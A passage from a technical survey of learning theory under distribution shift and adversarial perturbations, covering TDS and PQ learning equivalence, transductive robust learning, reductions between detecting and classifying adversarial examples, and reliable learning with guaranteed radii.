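### Whole-set refusal is as powerful as per-input rejection

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that TDS and PQ learning are equivalent, up to polynomial factors, if the learners must work for every training distribution. A TDS learner seems much weaker because it must accept or refuse all inputs together, while a PQ learner can reject individual ones. The conversion above turns a PQ learner into a TDS learner, and the new result turns any TDS learner into a PQ learner.

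Suppose the TDS learner uses m test inputs. If it almost always accepts, the PQ learner can use the TDS learner's classifier and reject nothing. If the TDS learner instead refuses with probability at least 2%, its decision gives evidence about whether the inputs came from P, because it must accept with probability at least 99% when they do.

Replacing m inputs from P one at a time with inputs from Q yields a test for single inputs. The probability of acceptance falls from at least 99% to at most 98% over the m replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.01/m or more. If the other m − 1 inputs are fixed at suitable values, the learner's decision depends only on the remaining input and gives a weak clue about whether it came from P or Q. For m = 1,000, this clue is better than chance by only about one part in 100,000.

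Standard boosting would combine many such clues by reweighting the data. But the TDS learner may accept the reweighted data, and its classifier is then accurate only for the reweighted test distribution, which is of no use for Q. The new algorithm partitions the inputs into regions instead. It sends each input through a branching program, a network of nodes where a weak test at each node decides whether the input moves left or right. Inputs from P tend to drift one way and inputs from Q the other. The inputs that reach a node form a region, and the algorithm runs the TDS learner again on the training and test data in that region. It stops splitting a region in any of three cases:

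- The TDS learner accepts, so its classifier answers there.
- The region contains almost none of P, so the PQ learner rejects it.
- The region contains almost none of Q, so any answer will do.

For example, suppose there are three regions, A, B and C.

| Region | Share of P | Share of Q | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 54.5% | answer, with an error of 1% inside the region |
| B | 0.4% | 45% | reject |
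| C | 39.6% | 0.5% | answer 1 |

The combined learner rejects 0.4% of P. Its error on Q is at most the whole 0.5% in region C plus 1% of 54.5%, or about 1%.

An input may have to pass through on the order of m²·log(1/ε) nodes before its drift outweighs the random variation. With m = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is 4.6 million nodes, ignoring constants. The method makes polynomially many calls to the TDS learner, but it is far from practical.

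The theorem is mainly used to transfer hardness from other learning problems to TDS learning. A TDS learner for conjunctions that works for every training distribution would also learn DNF formulas, which was still an open problem in May 2026. For linear classifiers, TDS learning with error ε is at least as hard as ordinary learning of intersections of about 1/ε linear classifiers, and nobody then had a polynomial-time algorithm even for intersections of two. Unless these problems are easy, efficient TDS learners need assumptions about the training distribution, as in the work from 2023 on.

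The theorem applies under assumptions, such as bounded inputs, that still hold when the inputs are restricted to any one region. It does not turn a TDS learner for Gaussian inputs into a PQ learner, because Gaussian inputs restricted to one region are no longer Gaussian.

### Linear classifiers with queries

Klivans and colleagues also avoided the hardness for linear classifiers by letting the learner query the correct label of any input it chooses before it sees the test set. With these queries, a PQ learner for linear classifiers runs in polynomial time for every training distribution.

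If the boundary passes through the origin and inputs are scaled to length 1, the correct label, +1 or −1, is the sign of w·x for an unknown vector w of length 1. To estimate w, the learner queries random Gaussian points, multiplies each by its label, averages the results and rescales the average. Once the estimate is within 0.1 of w, the learner answers every input whose estimated w·x is at least 0.2 in absolute value and rejects the others. The true w·x differs from the estimated value by at most 0.1, so it has the same sign and the answer is correct.

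This rule would reject nearly all the training inputs if most of them lay very close to the boundary. The learner therefore first applies a Forster transform, a change of coordinates that spreads the inputs out so that a reasonable share lies well away from any boundary. Each round then settles at least a fraction 1/(4p) of the remaining training inputs, and the learner repeats this on the rest. With p = 10 coordinates and a rejection rate of 1%, it needs at most 212 rounds.

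With high probability, every answer the learner gives is correct, wherever the test input lies, so the learner doesn't need access to the test set. This is the reliable and useful learning of Rivest and Sloan. It does not contradict the earlier exponential lower bounds, which hold when the learner can query only points within a fixed ball. The method needs someone who can label random points, which is a problem for images because a random image looks like static.

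### Iterative Chow filtering

When queries are unavailable, the running time depends on the degree of the sandwiching polynomials. The 2024 filter requires a small average squared gap between them, and squaring gives heavy weight to rare, large gaps. If the gap is 10 on 0.1% of inputs and zero elsewhere, its average is 0.01 but its average square is 0.1. For DNF formulas with s terms, the best known polynomials with a small average squared gap have a degree of about √s, while a degree of about log² s is enough for a small average gap. When s grows from one million to 100 million, √s grows tenfold and log² s less than doubles.

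*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* shows that a small average gap is enough for PQ learning. The algorithm fits a classifier h to the training data by polynomial regression, then filters the test inputs using averages of p(x)h(x) and p(x)(1 − h(x)), where p is a polynomial. When p is a single power or product of coordinates, such an average is called a Chow parameter.

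A filter cannot make these averages match exactly. Suppose the training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, the test inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and h outputs 1 for inputs of at least 0 and 0 otherwise. The average of h is 1/2 in training and 1 on the test set. Any filter that rejects little of P must accept almost all the inputs between 0 and 1, so the averages still differ. But for any polynomial that is never negative, the average of h times the polynomial is twice as large on the test set as in training. The new method therefore requires only that such averages grow by at most a chosen factor R from training to test, apart from a small additive error.

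The transfer lemma shows why this is enough. Let l and u be polynomials with l ≤ f ≤ u everywhere. The classifier h can be wrong by answering 1 where f is 0, or 0 where f is 1. At every input,

h·(1 − f) ≤ h·(1 − l) and (1 − h)·f ≤ (1 − h)·u.

The left-hand sides are 1 exactly when h makes the corresponding mistake, so their averages over the accepted test inputs add up to the error. The right-hand sides contain polynomials that are never negative, so the filter limits their averages to R times the training averages, plus ε/4 each. In training, each right-hand average exceeds the corresponding mistake rate by at most the average gap between l and u. If that gap is at most ε/(4R), the error on the accepted test inputs is at most

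R·(share of training inputs where h and f differ) + ε.

The learner doesn't know l and u, because they depend on f. For inputs where h gives a particular answer, the filter therefore uses convex optimization to search all low-degree polynomials for one that is small on average in training but large on the accepted test inputs. If it finds one, there is a threshold that the polynomial exceeds on a share of the test set more than R times the corresponding share in training, and the filter rejects the test inputs above that threshold. As with the weight Λ in Rejectron, this limits total rejections to about 1/R of P. With R = 20 and a classifier that differs from f on 0.1% of training inputs, the learner rejects at most about 5% of P and its error is at most 2% + ε.

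The filter also gives a tolerant TDS learner. With R = 2 and noise-free labels, its error is at most 2θ + ε plus twice the error of h in training. Regression can make this last term as small as desired.

Some of the new running times are polynomial only when the error and rejection rates are fixed. For classifiers that threshold a degree-2 polynomial, under a Gaussian distribution, the exponent of p grows like 1/(εη)⁸, where ε is the error rate and η is the rejection rate. If both rates are 10%, 1/(εη)⁸ is 10¹⁶, before constants. It is still unknown whether efficient PQ learning needs sandwiching polynomials.

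The table lists the main results, where p is the number of coordinates. Exponents omit constants and logarithmic factors, and "fixed rates" means that the error and rejection rates are treated as constants.

| Class | Training distribution | Running time | What the learner rejects | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parities | any | polynomial | single inputs | 2021, *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* |
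| Linear, boundary through the origin | log-concave, such as Gaussian | polynomial | whole test set | 2023, Klivans and colleagues |
| Linear, noise-free labels | Gaussian | p^log(1/ε) | single inputs, or whole set with tolerance | 2024, *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* |
| Linear, noisy labels | Gaussian or uniform bits | p^(1/ε⁴) for single inputs, p^(1/ε²) for the whole set | either, with tolerance for the whole set | 2024, *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* |
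| Sigmoid networks, one hidden layer | bounded, with few extreme polynomial values | polynomial | whole test set | 2025, Chandrasekaran and colleagues |
| Linear, with label queries | any | polynomial | single inputs | 2026, Klivans and colleagues |
| DNF formulas with s terms | uniform bits | p^(log² s) at fixed rates | single inputs | 2026, *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* |
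| Functions of a fixed number of linear classifiers | log-concave | polynomial at fixed rates | single inputs | 2026, *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* |

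## 2021: labeling a perturbed test set all at once

PQ and TDS learners avoid errors by rejecting inputs, so they don't suit applications that need a label for every input. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) removes rejection but keeps access to the test set, and in return assumes a weaker adversary. As in 2019, the adversary can only replace an input x with a member of the perturbation set U(x), and the learner knows U. The order of moves is as follows:

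1. Nature draws n labeled training examples and n test examples independently from D.
2. The adversary replaces each test input x with some z in U(x). It knows both samples, including the test labels, as well as D, U and the learner's algorithm. It may also perturb the training inputs in the same way, but it can't change their labels.
3. The learner receives the perturbed training inputs with their labels and the perturbed test inputs without labels. It must label every test input.

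The error is the share of test inputs whose assigned label differs from the correct label of the original input. The 2019 learner needed clean training inputs. Montasser and colleagues knew of no earlier guarantee that held when an adversary also perturbed the training inputs.

### The rule

When the learner receives an input z, it doesn't know which x the adversary started from, but it can determine the possible originals. They form the set U⁻¹(z), which contains every x for which z is in U(x). If the adversary can move an input by up to a distance γ, the possible originals of z are the points within γ of z. We assume the adversary may also leave an input unchanged, so z is one of its own possible originals.

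The learner picks any classifier h in H that meets two conditions:

- For every training input, h gives the correct label to all possible originals.
- For every test input, h gives the same label to all possible originals, whichever label that is.

It then labels the test inputs with h. The second condition needs no test labels. For neural networks, Montasser and colleagues suggest adversarial training on both sets at once, to make the network's predictions correct and robust on the training inputs and robust on the test inputs.

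The six-point class from 2019 shows how the second condition helps. Each of its classifiers has holes near two of the six points, and proper inductive learners fail because they can't tell which four points are in use.

The transductive learner makes no errors on this class. To exploit a hole near a point in use, the adversary has to submit the hole as a test input. The possible originals then include both the hole, where the classifier outputs 0, and the nearby point, where it outputs 1. This violates the second condition, so the learner cannot pick that classifier. If the adversary submits any other input, the hole causes no error. The classifier whose holes lie near the two unused points always meets both conditions, so the learner always has a classifier to pick.

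### Proof of the error bound

Suppose first that some classifier in H always meets both conditions, whatever the adversary does. The proof has three steps.

The first step moves the problem from the perturbed inputs to the originals, which the learner never sees. Let z be a perturbed test input and x its original. Since x is among the possible originals of z, the second condition implies h(z) = h(x). So h makes the same number of errors on the clean test set as on the perturbed one. The first condition implies that h is correct on every original training input.

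The second step applies the swapping argument from the proof for Rejectron to errors instead of rejections. A fixed labeling of the 2n originals can mislead the learner only if all its errors fall in the test half. If the test error exceeds ε, there are more than εn errors, so the probability that they all fall in the test half is at most 2^(−εn).

The third step deals with the adversary's choices. Its perturbations influence which h the learner picks, but any h in H labels the 2n originals in one of at most (2n)^d ways, by Sauer's lemma. The probability that any of these labelings misleads the learner is at most

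(2n)^d · 2^(−εn).

Setting this equal to δ gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all perturbations of both samples and every h that meets the two conditions, the error on the perturbed test set is at most

ε = (d·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is (10 × 17.6 + 6.6)/100,000, or about 0.18%, so the learner makes at most 182 errors. Ordinary learning has the same bound, so the adversary does not weaken the guarantee here. In 2021, the best bound for an inductive learner was exponential in d. To guarantee an error of at most 1%, the transductive learner needs about 15,600 training examples and as many test inputs, while Rejectron needs millions against arbitrary inputs.

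### The relaxed robust shattering dimension

The third step counts every labeling that H can produce, but the learner only picks classifiers that are constant on many sets of possible originals. Montasser and colleagues therefore replaced d with a smaller quantity, the relaxed robust shattering dimension. In the theorem's version of the definition, a set of inputs x₁, ..., x_k is shattered in the relaxed sense if, for every choice of labels y₁, ..., y_k, there are perturbations z_i in U(x_i) and a classifier in H that gives the label y_i to all possible originals of z_i, for every i. The dimension, r, is the size of the largest such set.

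Since x_i is itself a possible original of z_i, a set shattered in this sense is also shattered in the ordinary sense, so r is at most d. The dimension is called "relaxed" because the choice of originals may depend on the whole labeling, whereas the robust shattering dimension of 2019 fixes two originals for each point in advance.

The bound also holds with r in place of d, because Sauer's lemma applies to r too. The learner's possible choices produce a set of labelings of the 2n originals. If these labelings include every combination of labels on some subset of the originals, that subset is shattered in the relaxed sense, so it has at most r points. By Sauer's lemma, there are then at most about (2n)^r labelings.

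r can be far smaller than d. Let H contain every classifier on the inputs from 0 to 1, so that d is infinite, and let the adversary move an input by up to 0.1. Then r is only 5. The points 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are shattered even without any perturbation, because their sets of possible originals do not overlap. Six points cannot be shattered. If their labels alternate between 0 and 1, their sets of possible originals must be six separate intervals. Four of these have length 0.2 and the two at the ends have length at least 0.1, so their total length is at least 1, which leaves no room for gaps. With 100,000 examples, the bound is 0.095%, provided that inputs with different labels are more than 0.4 apart.

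### The price: a doubled radius

The theorem's requirement of 0.4 in this example is twice the gap needed for a perfect classifier to exist. An adversary that moves inputs by up to 0.1 can bring two inputs together only if they are at most 0.2 apart, so a gap slightly above 0.2 would be enough.

The reason is that h must be constant on all possible originals of every z that the adversary can submit. Starting from x, the adversary can reach any z in U(x), and from there the possible originals extend further. Together they form the set

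U⁻¹(U)(x) = all inputs that share at least one perturbation with x.

If U(x) is a ball of radius γ, this set is the ball of radius 2γ. The theorem holds if some classifier in H has zero robust risk against this larger set, although the real adversary can still only choose points in U(x). Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, describe the larger set as two perturbations, one after another. They study inductive learners that are tested against perturbations of radius γ but compared with the best classifier at a slightly larger radius, which may exceed γ by any chosen percentage.

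Threshold classifiers give an example where the larger benchmark is worse. Let the inputs be uniform on two intervals, from 0 to 0.35 with label 0 and from 0.65 to 1 with label 1, and let the adversary move an input by up to 0.1. The threshold at 0.5 then has zero robust risk. But at radius 0.2, it fails on inputs between 0.3 and 0.35 and between 0.65 and 0.7. These make up one seventh of the data, and no other threshold does better, so the benchmark is 14.3% instead of zero.

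In the worst case, the benchmark is useless, because the best robust risk can be 1 against the larger set even when it is 0 against U. Montasser and colleagues note that this happens for some classes of VC dimension 1. A small change to the four classifiers from 2019 produces such a case. The inputs are 0 and 10, both with the label 1, and the adversary can move them by up to 1. Classifier A originally has no holes. Now suppose all four classifiers also output 0 at 1.1 and 11.1. The adversary can't reach these two points from 0 or 10, so A still has robust risk 0. The larger set allows moves of up to 2, which puts both points within reach, so every classifier has robust risk 1 against it.

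The learner's rule fails too. Suppose the adversary moves the test inputs to 0.4 and 10.4. The possible originals of 0.4 include both 0 and 1.1, and each of the four classifiers gives these two points different labels. The same is true of 10.4 and its possible originals. No classifier meets the second condition on any test input, so the learner can't use that condition to choose between A, which labels every test input correctly, and D, which gets them all wrong.

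### When no classifier meets the conditions

If no classifier in H meets both conditions, the learner picks the h in H that minimizes the larger of two fractions: the fraction of training inputs where h mislabels at least one possible original, and the fraction of test inputs where h is not constant on the possible originals.

Let OPT be the lowest robust risk in H against the larger set. Montasser and colleagues proved that the error on the perturbed test set is at most

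2·OPT + O(√((d + log(1/δ))/n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor of 2 arises because the learner can lose OPT twice. Suppose OPT is 5%, and ignore sampling error. Whatever the adversary does, the best classifier violates the conditions on at most 5% of each set, so the learner's choice does too. It is therefore wrong on at most 5% of the original training inputs and, by uniform convergence, on at most 5% of the original test inputs. On another 5% of the test inputs, it may label the perturbed input differently from the original. Together, these errors can reach 10%. In the threshold example, the bound is at least 28.6%, even though the class contains a classifier that the real adversary cannot fool.

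The theorem also gives a bound of 3·OPT plus a term with r in place of d. The printed proof of this bound has a gap because it replaces a term that depends on the binary entropy of OPT with OPT itself, which is much smaller. When OPT is 1%, the entropy term is about 33%. The bound with the factor of 2 does not rely on this step.

### Converting one kind of learner into the other

Without an adversary, the inductive and transductive settings are almost equally hard, because a learner for one can be turned into a learner for the other.

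An inductive learner can be converted into a transductive one by using the classifier it outputs to label each test input. The expected fraction of errors in the test set equals the classifier's expected error.

In the other direction, the learner has to label a single new input x with a method designed to label a whole test set. If the transductive method works for a test set of size one, the learner can run it on x. If the method needs more test inputs, the learner takes them from its training data. With 2,000 training examples, for instance, it keeps 1,000 as labeled data and removes the labels from 999 others. It shuffles x in with these 999 to form a test set of 1,000, runs the transductive method, and keeps the label for x. All 1,000 inputs come from the same distribution, so x is no more likely to be mislabeled than any other. If the method mislabels 1% of such a test set on average,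 it mislabels x with probability 1%.

### The step that fails under attack

The first conversion still works when there is an adversary. If the classifier has a robust risk of 1%, the adversary can on average find a successful perturbation for 1% of the test inputs. Better inductive learners therefore also give better transductive learners. Montasser and colleagues had asked whether a transductive learner could compete with the best classifier against U itself. In 2026, Montasser and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* presented inductive learners that do so, with an error of order d/n in the realizable case if the training inputs are clean.

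The second conversion fails. The new input arrives as a perturbed z, and the transductive method expects the other 999 test inputs to be perturbed too. The learner only has their clean versions. It can use those, since leaving an input alone is an allowed perturbation, but the guarantee is then too weak. The two risks are

inductive: the average over i of [ the worst case over z_i of an error on input i ]

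transductive: the worst case over z₁, ..., z_m of [ the share of inputs with an error ].

With a test set of 1,000 inputs, the adversary in the inductive case knows which input counts and can choose a perturbation that causes an error on it while the other 999 stay clean. In the transductive case, the adversary must commit to one set of perturbations for the whole test set, and it succeeds only if that set causes many errors at once. The learner can also use what the perturbed inputs have in common. A transductive guarantee of 0.1% allows one error in the 1,000 inputs, so the inductive risk is still 100% if the adversary can always make that error fall on its target.

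This can happen with the 2021 rule. Let the inputs be whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, all equally likely and all with the label 0. The adversary can move an input by up to 0.1. For each whole number k from 0 to 1,000,000, H contains a classifier that outputs 1 within 0.4 of k and 0 elsewhere. The classifier for k = 0 makes no errors, even at the doubled radius of 0.2.

The rule allows the learner to pick any classifier whose number k is not in the training set. Suppose the learner picks the one centered on the test input farthest from a whole number, whenever the rule permits it. On a perturbed test set of 1,000 inputs, the learner typically makes one error, or 0.1%, because the classifier outputs 1 around only one number. After the conversion, the other 999 test inputs are clean whole numbers. When the adversary moves its target by 0.1, the target becomes the only input that isn't a whole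 number, so the learner picks the classifier centered on it and gets it wrong. The attack fails only if the target's number is also in the training set, which happens with probability about 0.1%, so the converted learner's robust risk is about 99.9%.

The example shows only that the transductive theorem alone implies nothing about the inductive case. It does not show that inductive robust learning is harder, because a different choice among the permitted classifiers would avoid the problem. Montasser and colleagues suggested looking for transductive methods that work with a single test input, because the conversion still works under the attack for those methods. Montasser's 2023 thesis reports that this approach later led to an optimal inductive learner.

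### Why the learner can stay within the class

The transductive learner labels the test set with a member of H, although for some classes no proper inductive learner succeeds. The benchmark's larger radius does not explain this difference. In the six-point class, the points are so far apart that the classifier with its holes near the unused points is also perfect at the doubled radius, yet proper inductive learners still fail. In *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) proved more generally that, however much larger the benchmark's radius is than the adversary's, there is a class of VC dimension 1 on which every proper inductive learner fails.

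Montasser and colleagues show that any transductive learner can be made proper with only a small increase in errors, because it only has to label a finite list of inputs. Suppose a learner has labeled 1,000 perturbed test inputs with 20 errors, and some classifier in H is perfect against U. The learner then finds the labeling closest to its own among those that H can produce on these inputs. The correct labeling is one of them and differs from the learner's in 20 places, so the closest one differs in at most 20 places and has at most 40 errors.

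The error at most doubles in the realizable case. In the agnostic case, let opt be the lowest robust risk in H against U. If the original learner has an error of opt + ε, the best classifier's labeling differs from the learner's on at most a 2·opt + ε fraction of the test inputs. The closest labeling differs from the learner's on no more inputs than that, so its error is at most 3·opt + 2ε.

An inductive learner cannot use this trick, because a classifier can be very close to a robust one and still have a high robust risk. In the six-point class, a majority vote of three classifiers always outputs 1 and is perfectly robust. Every classifier in the class differs from this vote at only two points on the line. But if those two points lie near inputs that occur in the data, the adversary can move half of all inputs onto them, and the robust risk is 1/2.

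## From 2021: whether detecting a perturbed input is easier than classifying it

The transductive learner labels every perturbed input but needs the whole test set first. An inductive learner processes each input separately, and with rejection it can decline to label those that look altered. Detecting an alteration seems easier than labeling the input, because a learner might detect that an image was altered without being able to identify what the original showed.

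### Ten detectors that failed

By 2017, most methods for labeling adversarial images correctly had turned out not to work, and researchers began to build detectors instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Some detectors used a second neural network trained to tell altered images from natural ones. Others used statistical tests, or blurred and randomized the input.

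Six of the ten detectors worked much less well than their papers had reported, even against an adversary that didn't know a detector was there. Carlini and Wagner also designed attacks for an adversary that knew everything about the detector, which searched for images that would fool both the classifier and the detector. Against these attacks, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

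One of these defenses adds an eleventh class, for adversarial images, to a classifier of handwritten digits. It flagged 98.5% of the images from an attack designed without regard to the defense. An attack designed to evade the defense succeeded every time, and the average change to the image, measured as Euclidean distance, rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

### From a detector to a classifier at half the radius

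These failures could have been due to flaws in the particular detectors. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022), first released in 2021, gave a more general reason for doubt.

The adversary can move an input by up to a distance γ. A detector is robust on an example (x, y) at radius γ if it labels x as y, without rejecting it, and either answers y or rejects on every other input within γ of x. Its robust risk is the probability that it is not robust on a random example.

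The theorem turns any detector with robust risk β at radius γ into a classifier that never rejects and has a robust risk of at most β at radius γ/2. Given an input z, the classifier works as follows:

1. If the detector accepts z, output the detector's label.
2. If not, search within γ/2 of z for an input that the detector accepts, and output the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

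For the proof, suppose that the detector is robust on (x, y) at radius γ, and that the adversary moves x to some z at most γ/2 away. If the detector accepts z, it gives z the label y. If it rejects z, the search always succeeds, because the detector accepts x, which is within γ/2 of z. Any input x′ that the search finds is also within γ/2 of z, so by the triangle inequality it is within γ of x. The detector accepts x′, so it must give x′ the label y. The classifier can therefore fail only on examples where the detector is not robust.

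In the previous section's example, inputs from 0 to 0.35 have label 0 and inputs from 0.65 to 1 have label 1. A detector that rejects everything in the gap is robust at any radius below 0.3, because the adversary has to move an input across the whole gap to cause a wrong answer. A threshold classifier has to switch labels somewhere in the gap. The best place is the midpoint, where it is robust only at radii below 0.15.

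Let γ be 0.28. If the adversary moves 0.35 to 0.49, the new classifier searches from 0.35 to 0.63, finds only 0.35, and correctly answers 0. If the adversary could move 0.35 to 0.63, the search would run from 0.49 to 0.77 and could find 0.65, which has the wrong label.

Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one. After two flips, 000 may arrive as 011, which is invalid but closer to 111 than to 000.

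### From a classifier to a detector at twice the radius

Tramèr also proved a converse, which turns a classifier that is robust at radius γ/2 into a detector that is robust at radius γ. The detector accepts an input z only if the classifier gives the same label to every input within γ/2 of z, and it then outputs that label. Suppose the classifier is robust on (x, y) and the adversary moves x to some z up to γ away. The midpoint between x and z is within γ/2 of both, so the classifier labels it y. If the detector accepts z, it therefore also outputs y.

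This direction lowers clean accuracy, because the detector answers correctly on a clean input only if the classifier is robust there. A classifier with 95% clean accuracy and 80% robust accuracy becomes a detector with 80% clean accuracy. The first construction does not lower clean accuracy.

Tramèr states the converse for every metric, but the proof needs midpoints, which exist for the usual distances between images with real-valued pixels but not for whole numbers with γ = 1. If 0 has the label 0 and 1 has the label 1, an accurate classifier is robust at radius 1/2, since no other whole number is that close. But no detector can classify both clean inputs correctly and be robust at radius 1.

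### Sample complexity and running time

Both constructions take a trained model and change only how it answers, so they need no extra training data. Up to the factor of two in the radius, detection and classification therefore have the same sample complexity. Lower bounds carry over too. In the mixture of two Gaussians from 2018, for example, a detector needs at least as many examples at twice the radius as a robust classifier does at the original one. Known trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy transfer in the same way. (For these, Tramèr writes half the radius, but the theorem supports only twice the radius.)

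The constructions do not preserve running time. For a neural network, the search in step 2 is a non-convex optimization problem with no known efficient solution. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can change by up to four levels in either direction, an exhaustive search would cover about 10^2,931 images. The theorem therefore does not directly give a practical classifier, although researchers later based a working defense on the reduction.

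### An audit of published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check whether published claims were plausible. Suppose a detector has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, when the adversary may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The theorem then implies that a classifier exists with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, though it would be slow. The best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255.

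The audit covered 14 detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, Tramèr added the rates of false positives, missed attacks and ordinary classifier errors. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these were 20%, 19% and 5%, so its robust accuracy would be at least 56% at a Euclidean distance of 4. The best classifier reached 10% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claimed results implied classifiers more robust than the best at the time. The table shows four of the detectors, and the third is one of the two exceptions.

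| Dataset | Size of attack | Robust accuracy implied by the detector's claims | Best classifier at half the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Euclidean distance 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 10/255 per pixel value | at least 76% | 30% |

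One claim, about attacks on MNIST at a distance of 8.9, could hardly have been true. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an adversary can turn one digit into another.

Most of the 14 papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and the audit treats those results as estimates of the worst case. The audit therefore doesn't prove that any particular detector fails, but stronger attacks later broke many of them.

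A claim to have built a good detector is more suspicious if a slow but very robust classifier would be surprising. Such a classifier would be unremarkable if unlimited computing time made robust classification easy. Tramèr argues that the bottleneck is data, because adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but does not reach it on new ones. The classifier in the theorem also uses its extra time only when it classifies an input, which should help less than unlimited time for training. The argument is reasonable, but nobody had proved that computing time cannot help on natural images.

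Results for defenses with mathematically proven accuracy fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, the best such classifier had 39% robust accuracy at radius 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255. When both radii were doubled, the classifier figure was 33% and the detector figure was 32%.

### What the reduction does not rule out

The theorem allows detectors to be robust at twice the radius that classifiers can achieve, which would be a real gain. Detectors could also be much faster than classifiers. For some artificial tasks, robust classifiers exist but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn one. An efficient detector for such a task would imply only a slow classifier, which is consistent with this hardness result.

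The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of a sticker's size does not obey it. Suppose the adversary can place one small sticker anywhere on an image. The search in step 2 changes a second small area, so it may find an image that differs from the original in two places. A detector that is robust to one sticker has no guarantee on such an image. The proof therefore needs a detector that is robust on all of U⁻¹(U)(x), the larger set that was also the benchmark for transductive learning.

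### Answers with a guaranteed radius

A low robust risk limits how often a detector fails, but doesn't tell the user which answers to trust. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, extended Rivest and Sloan's reliable learner to give a guarantee for each answer. For an input z, their learner outputs a label and a reliability radius r(z):

- If r(z) = −1, the learner abstains.
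- If r(z) = 0, the label is correct for z itself.
- If r(z) = η > 0, the label is correct provided that the adversary moved the input by less than η.

The guarantee assumes that the correct rule f belongs to H. It is stronger than the usual certificate of robustness, which only shows that small changes to an input won't alter the classifier's answer. A classifier that always outputs 1 satisfies that certificate at every input, even where that answer is wrong.

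The best possible radius depends on what counts as the correct label of a perturbed input. If it is f(z), the label of the submitted input z, the adversary's change doesn't matter, and the learner follows the unanimity rule, with an infinite radius wherever it answers. If it is f(x), the label of the original input x, then every input within η of z is a possible original. The learner can guarantee a radius of η only if all consistent classifiers, meaning those that fit the training data, agree on a single label for that whole ball. No learner can do better, because if two consistent classifiers disagree on a possible original, either could be correct. The robustly reliable region at level η contains all inputs with a radius of at least η.

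This is easy to compute for thresholds on the line. Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the largest training input with label 0 is 0.48, and the smallest with label 1 is 0.51. The consistent classifiers disagree only between these two points. If the original's label counts, the input 0.70 gets the label 1 with a radius of 0.19, and 0.40 gets the label 0 with a radius of 0.08. The input 0.51 gets the label 1 with a radius of 0, and the learner abstains on 0.50. At level 0.1, the region contains the inputs up to 0.38 and those from 0.61 upward.

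The adversary can push inputs out of this region, so Balcan and colleagues also measure the safely reliable region, which contains the original inputs that keep a radius of at least η₂ after any move of up to η₁. With both set to 0.1, the region covers inputs up to 0.28 and from 0.71 upwards, which make up 57% of the data. An input needs a margin of 0.2 because the adversary may move it 0.1 towards the boundary, and the learner, which receives only the moved input, must allow for a move of 0.1 in any direction. If only the submitted input's label counts, the share is 77%.

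Sometimes only people in one class have a reason to alter their inputs. For example, a loan applicant who doesn't qualify may alter the application, but one who qualifies has no reason to. If the consistent classifiers agree that an altered application should be denied, the original should be too, so only approvals need a margin. In the threshold example, with label 1 for approval, the safely reliable share is again 77%.

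For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, Balcan and colleagues proved similar bounds when the data follow a log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian, with mean zero and variance one in every direction. The share is at least 1 − 2(η₁ + η₂) when the original's label counts, 1 − 2η₁ when the submitted input's label counts, and 1 − (η₁ + η₂) in the loan case. Each bound is lower by a term that vanishes as the training set grows. For other distributions the region can be almost empty, as in El-Yaniv and Wiener's example with two arcs.

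The same guarantees hold if the test inputs come from a new distribution Q, but the learner may abstain more often. Suppose the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the true threshold is 0.5, and the data determine it to within 0.01. The uncertain region, from 0.49 to 0.51, contains 2% of the training distribution but 10% of Q if Q is uniform between 0.4 and 0.6.

To find the radius for a linear classifier, the learner looks for the point closest to z where two consistent classifiers disagree. This problem is again non-convex, and a solver that misses the closest point returns too large a radius, which would invalidate the guarantee. Balcan and colleagues left finding an efficient method for neural networks as an open problem.

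### Detection and mitigation with limited computing power

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) limits the adversary's computing time and data instead of the distance it can move an input. Its first version, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compares two kinds of defense. In both, the learner trains and publishes a model f but keeps some information private. The adversary studies f and submits a batch of inputs. After seeing the batch, the learner may draw fresh training examples before it responds.

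In defense by detection, the learner either flags the batch or lets f's answers stand. In defense by mitigation, it may also replace f's answers with its own. Either defense must meet three conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ, apart from a negligible term:

- f has an error of at most ε on natural inputs.
- The learner does not flag a natural batch.
- If more than a fraction ε of the final answers to the adversary's batch are wrong, the learner flags the batch.

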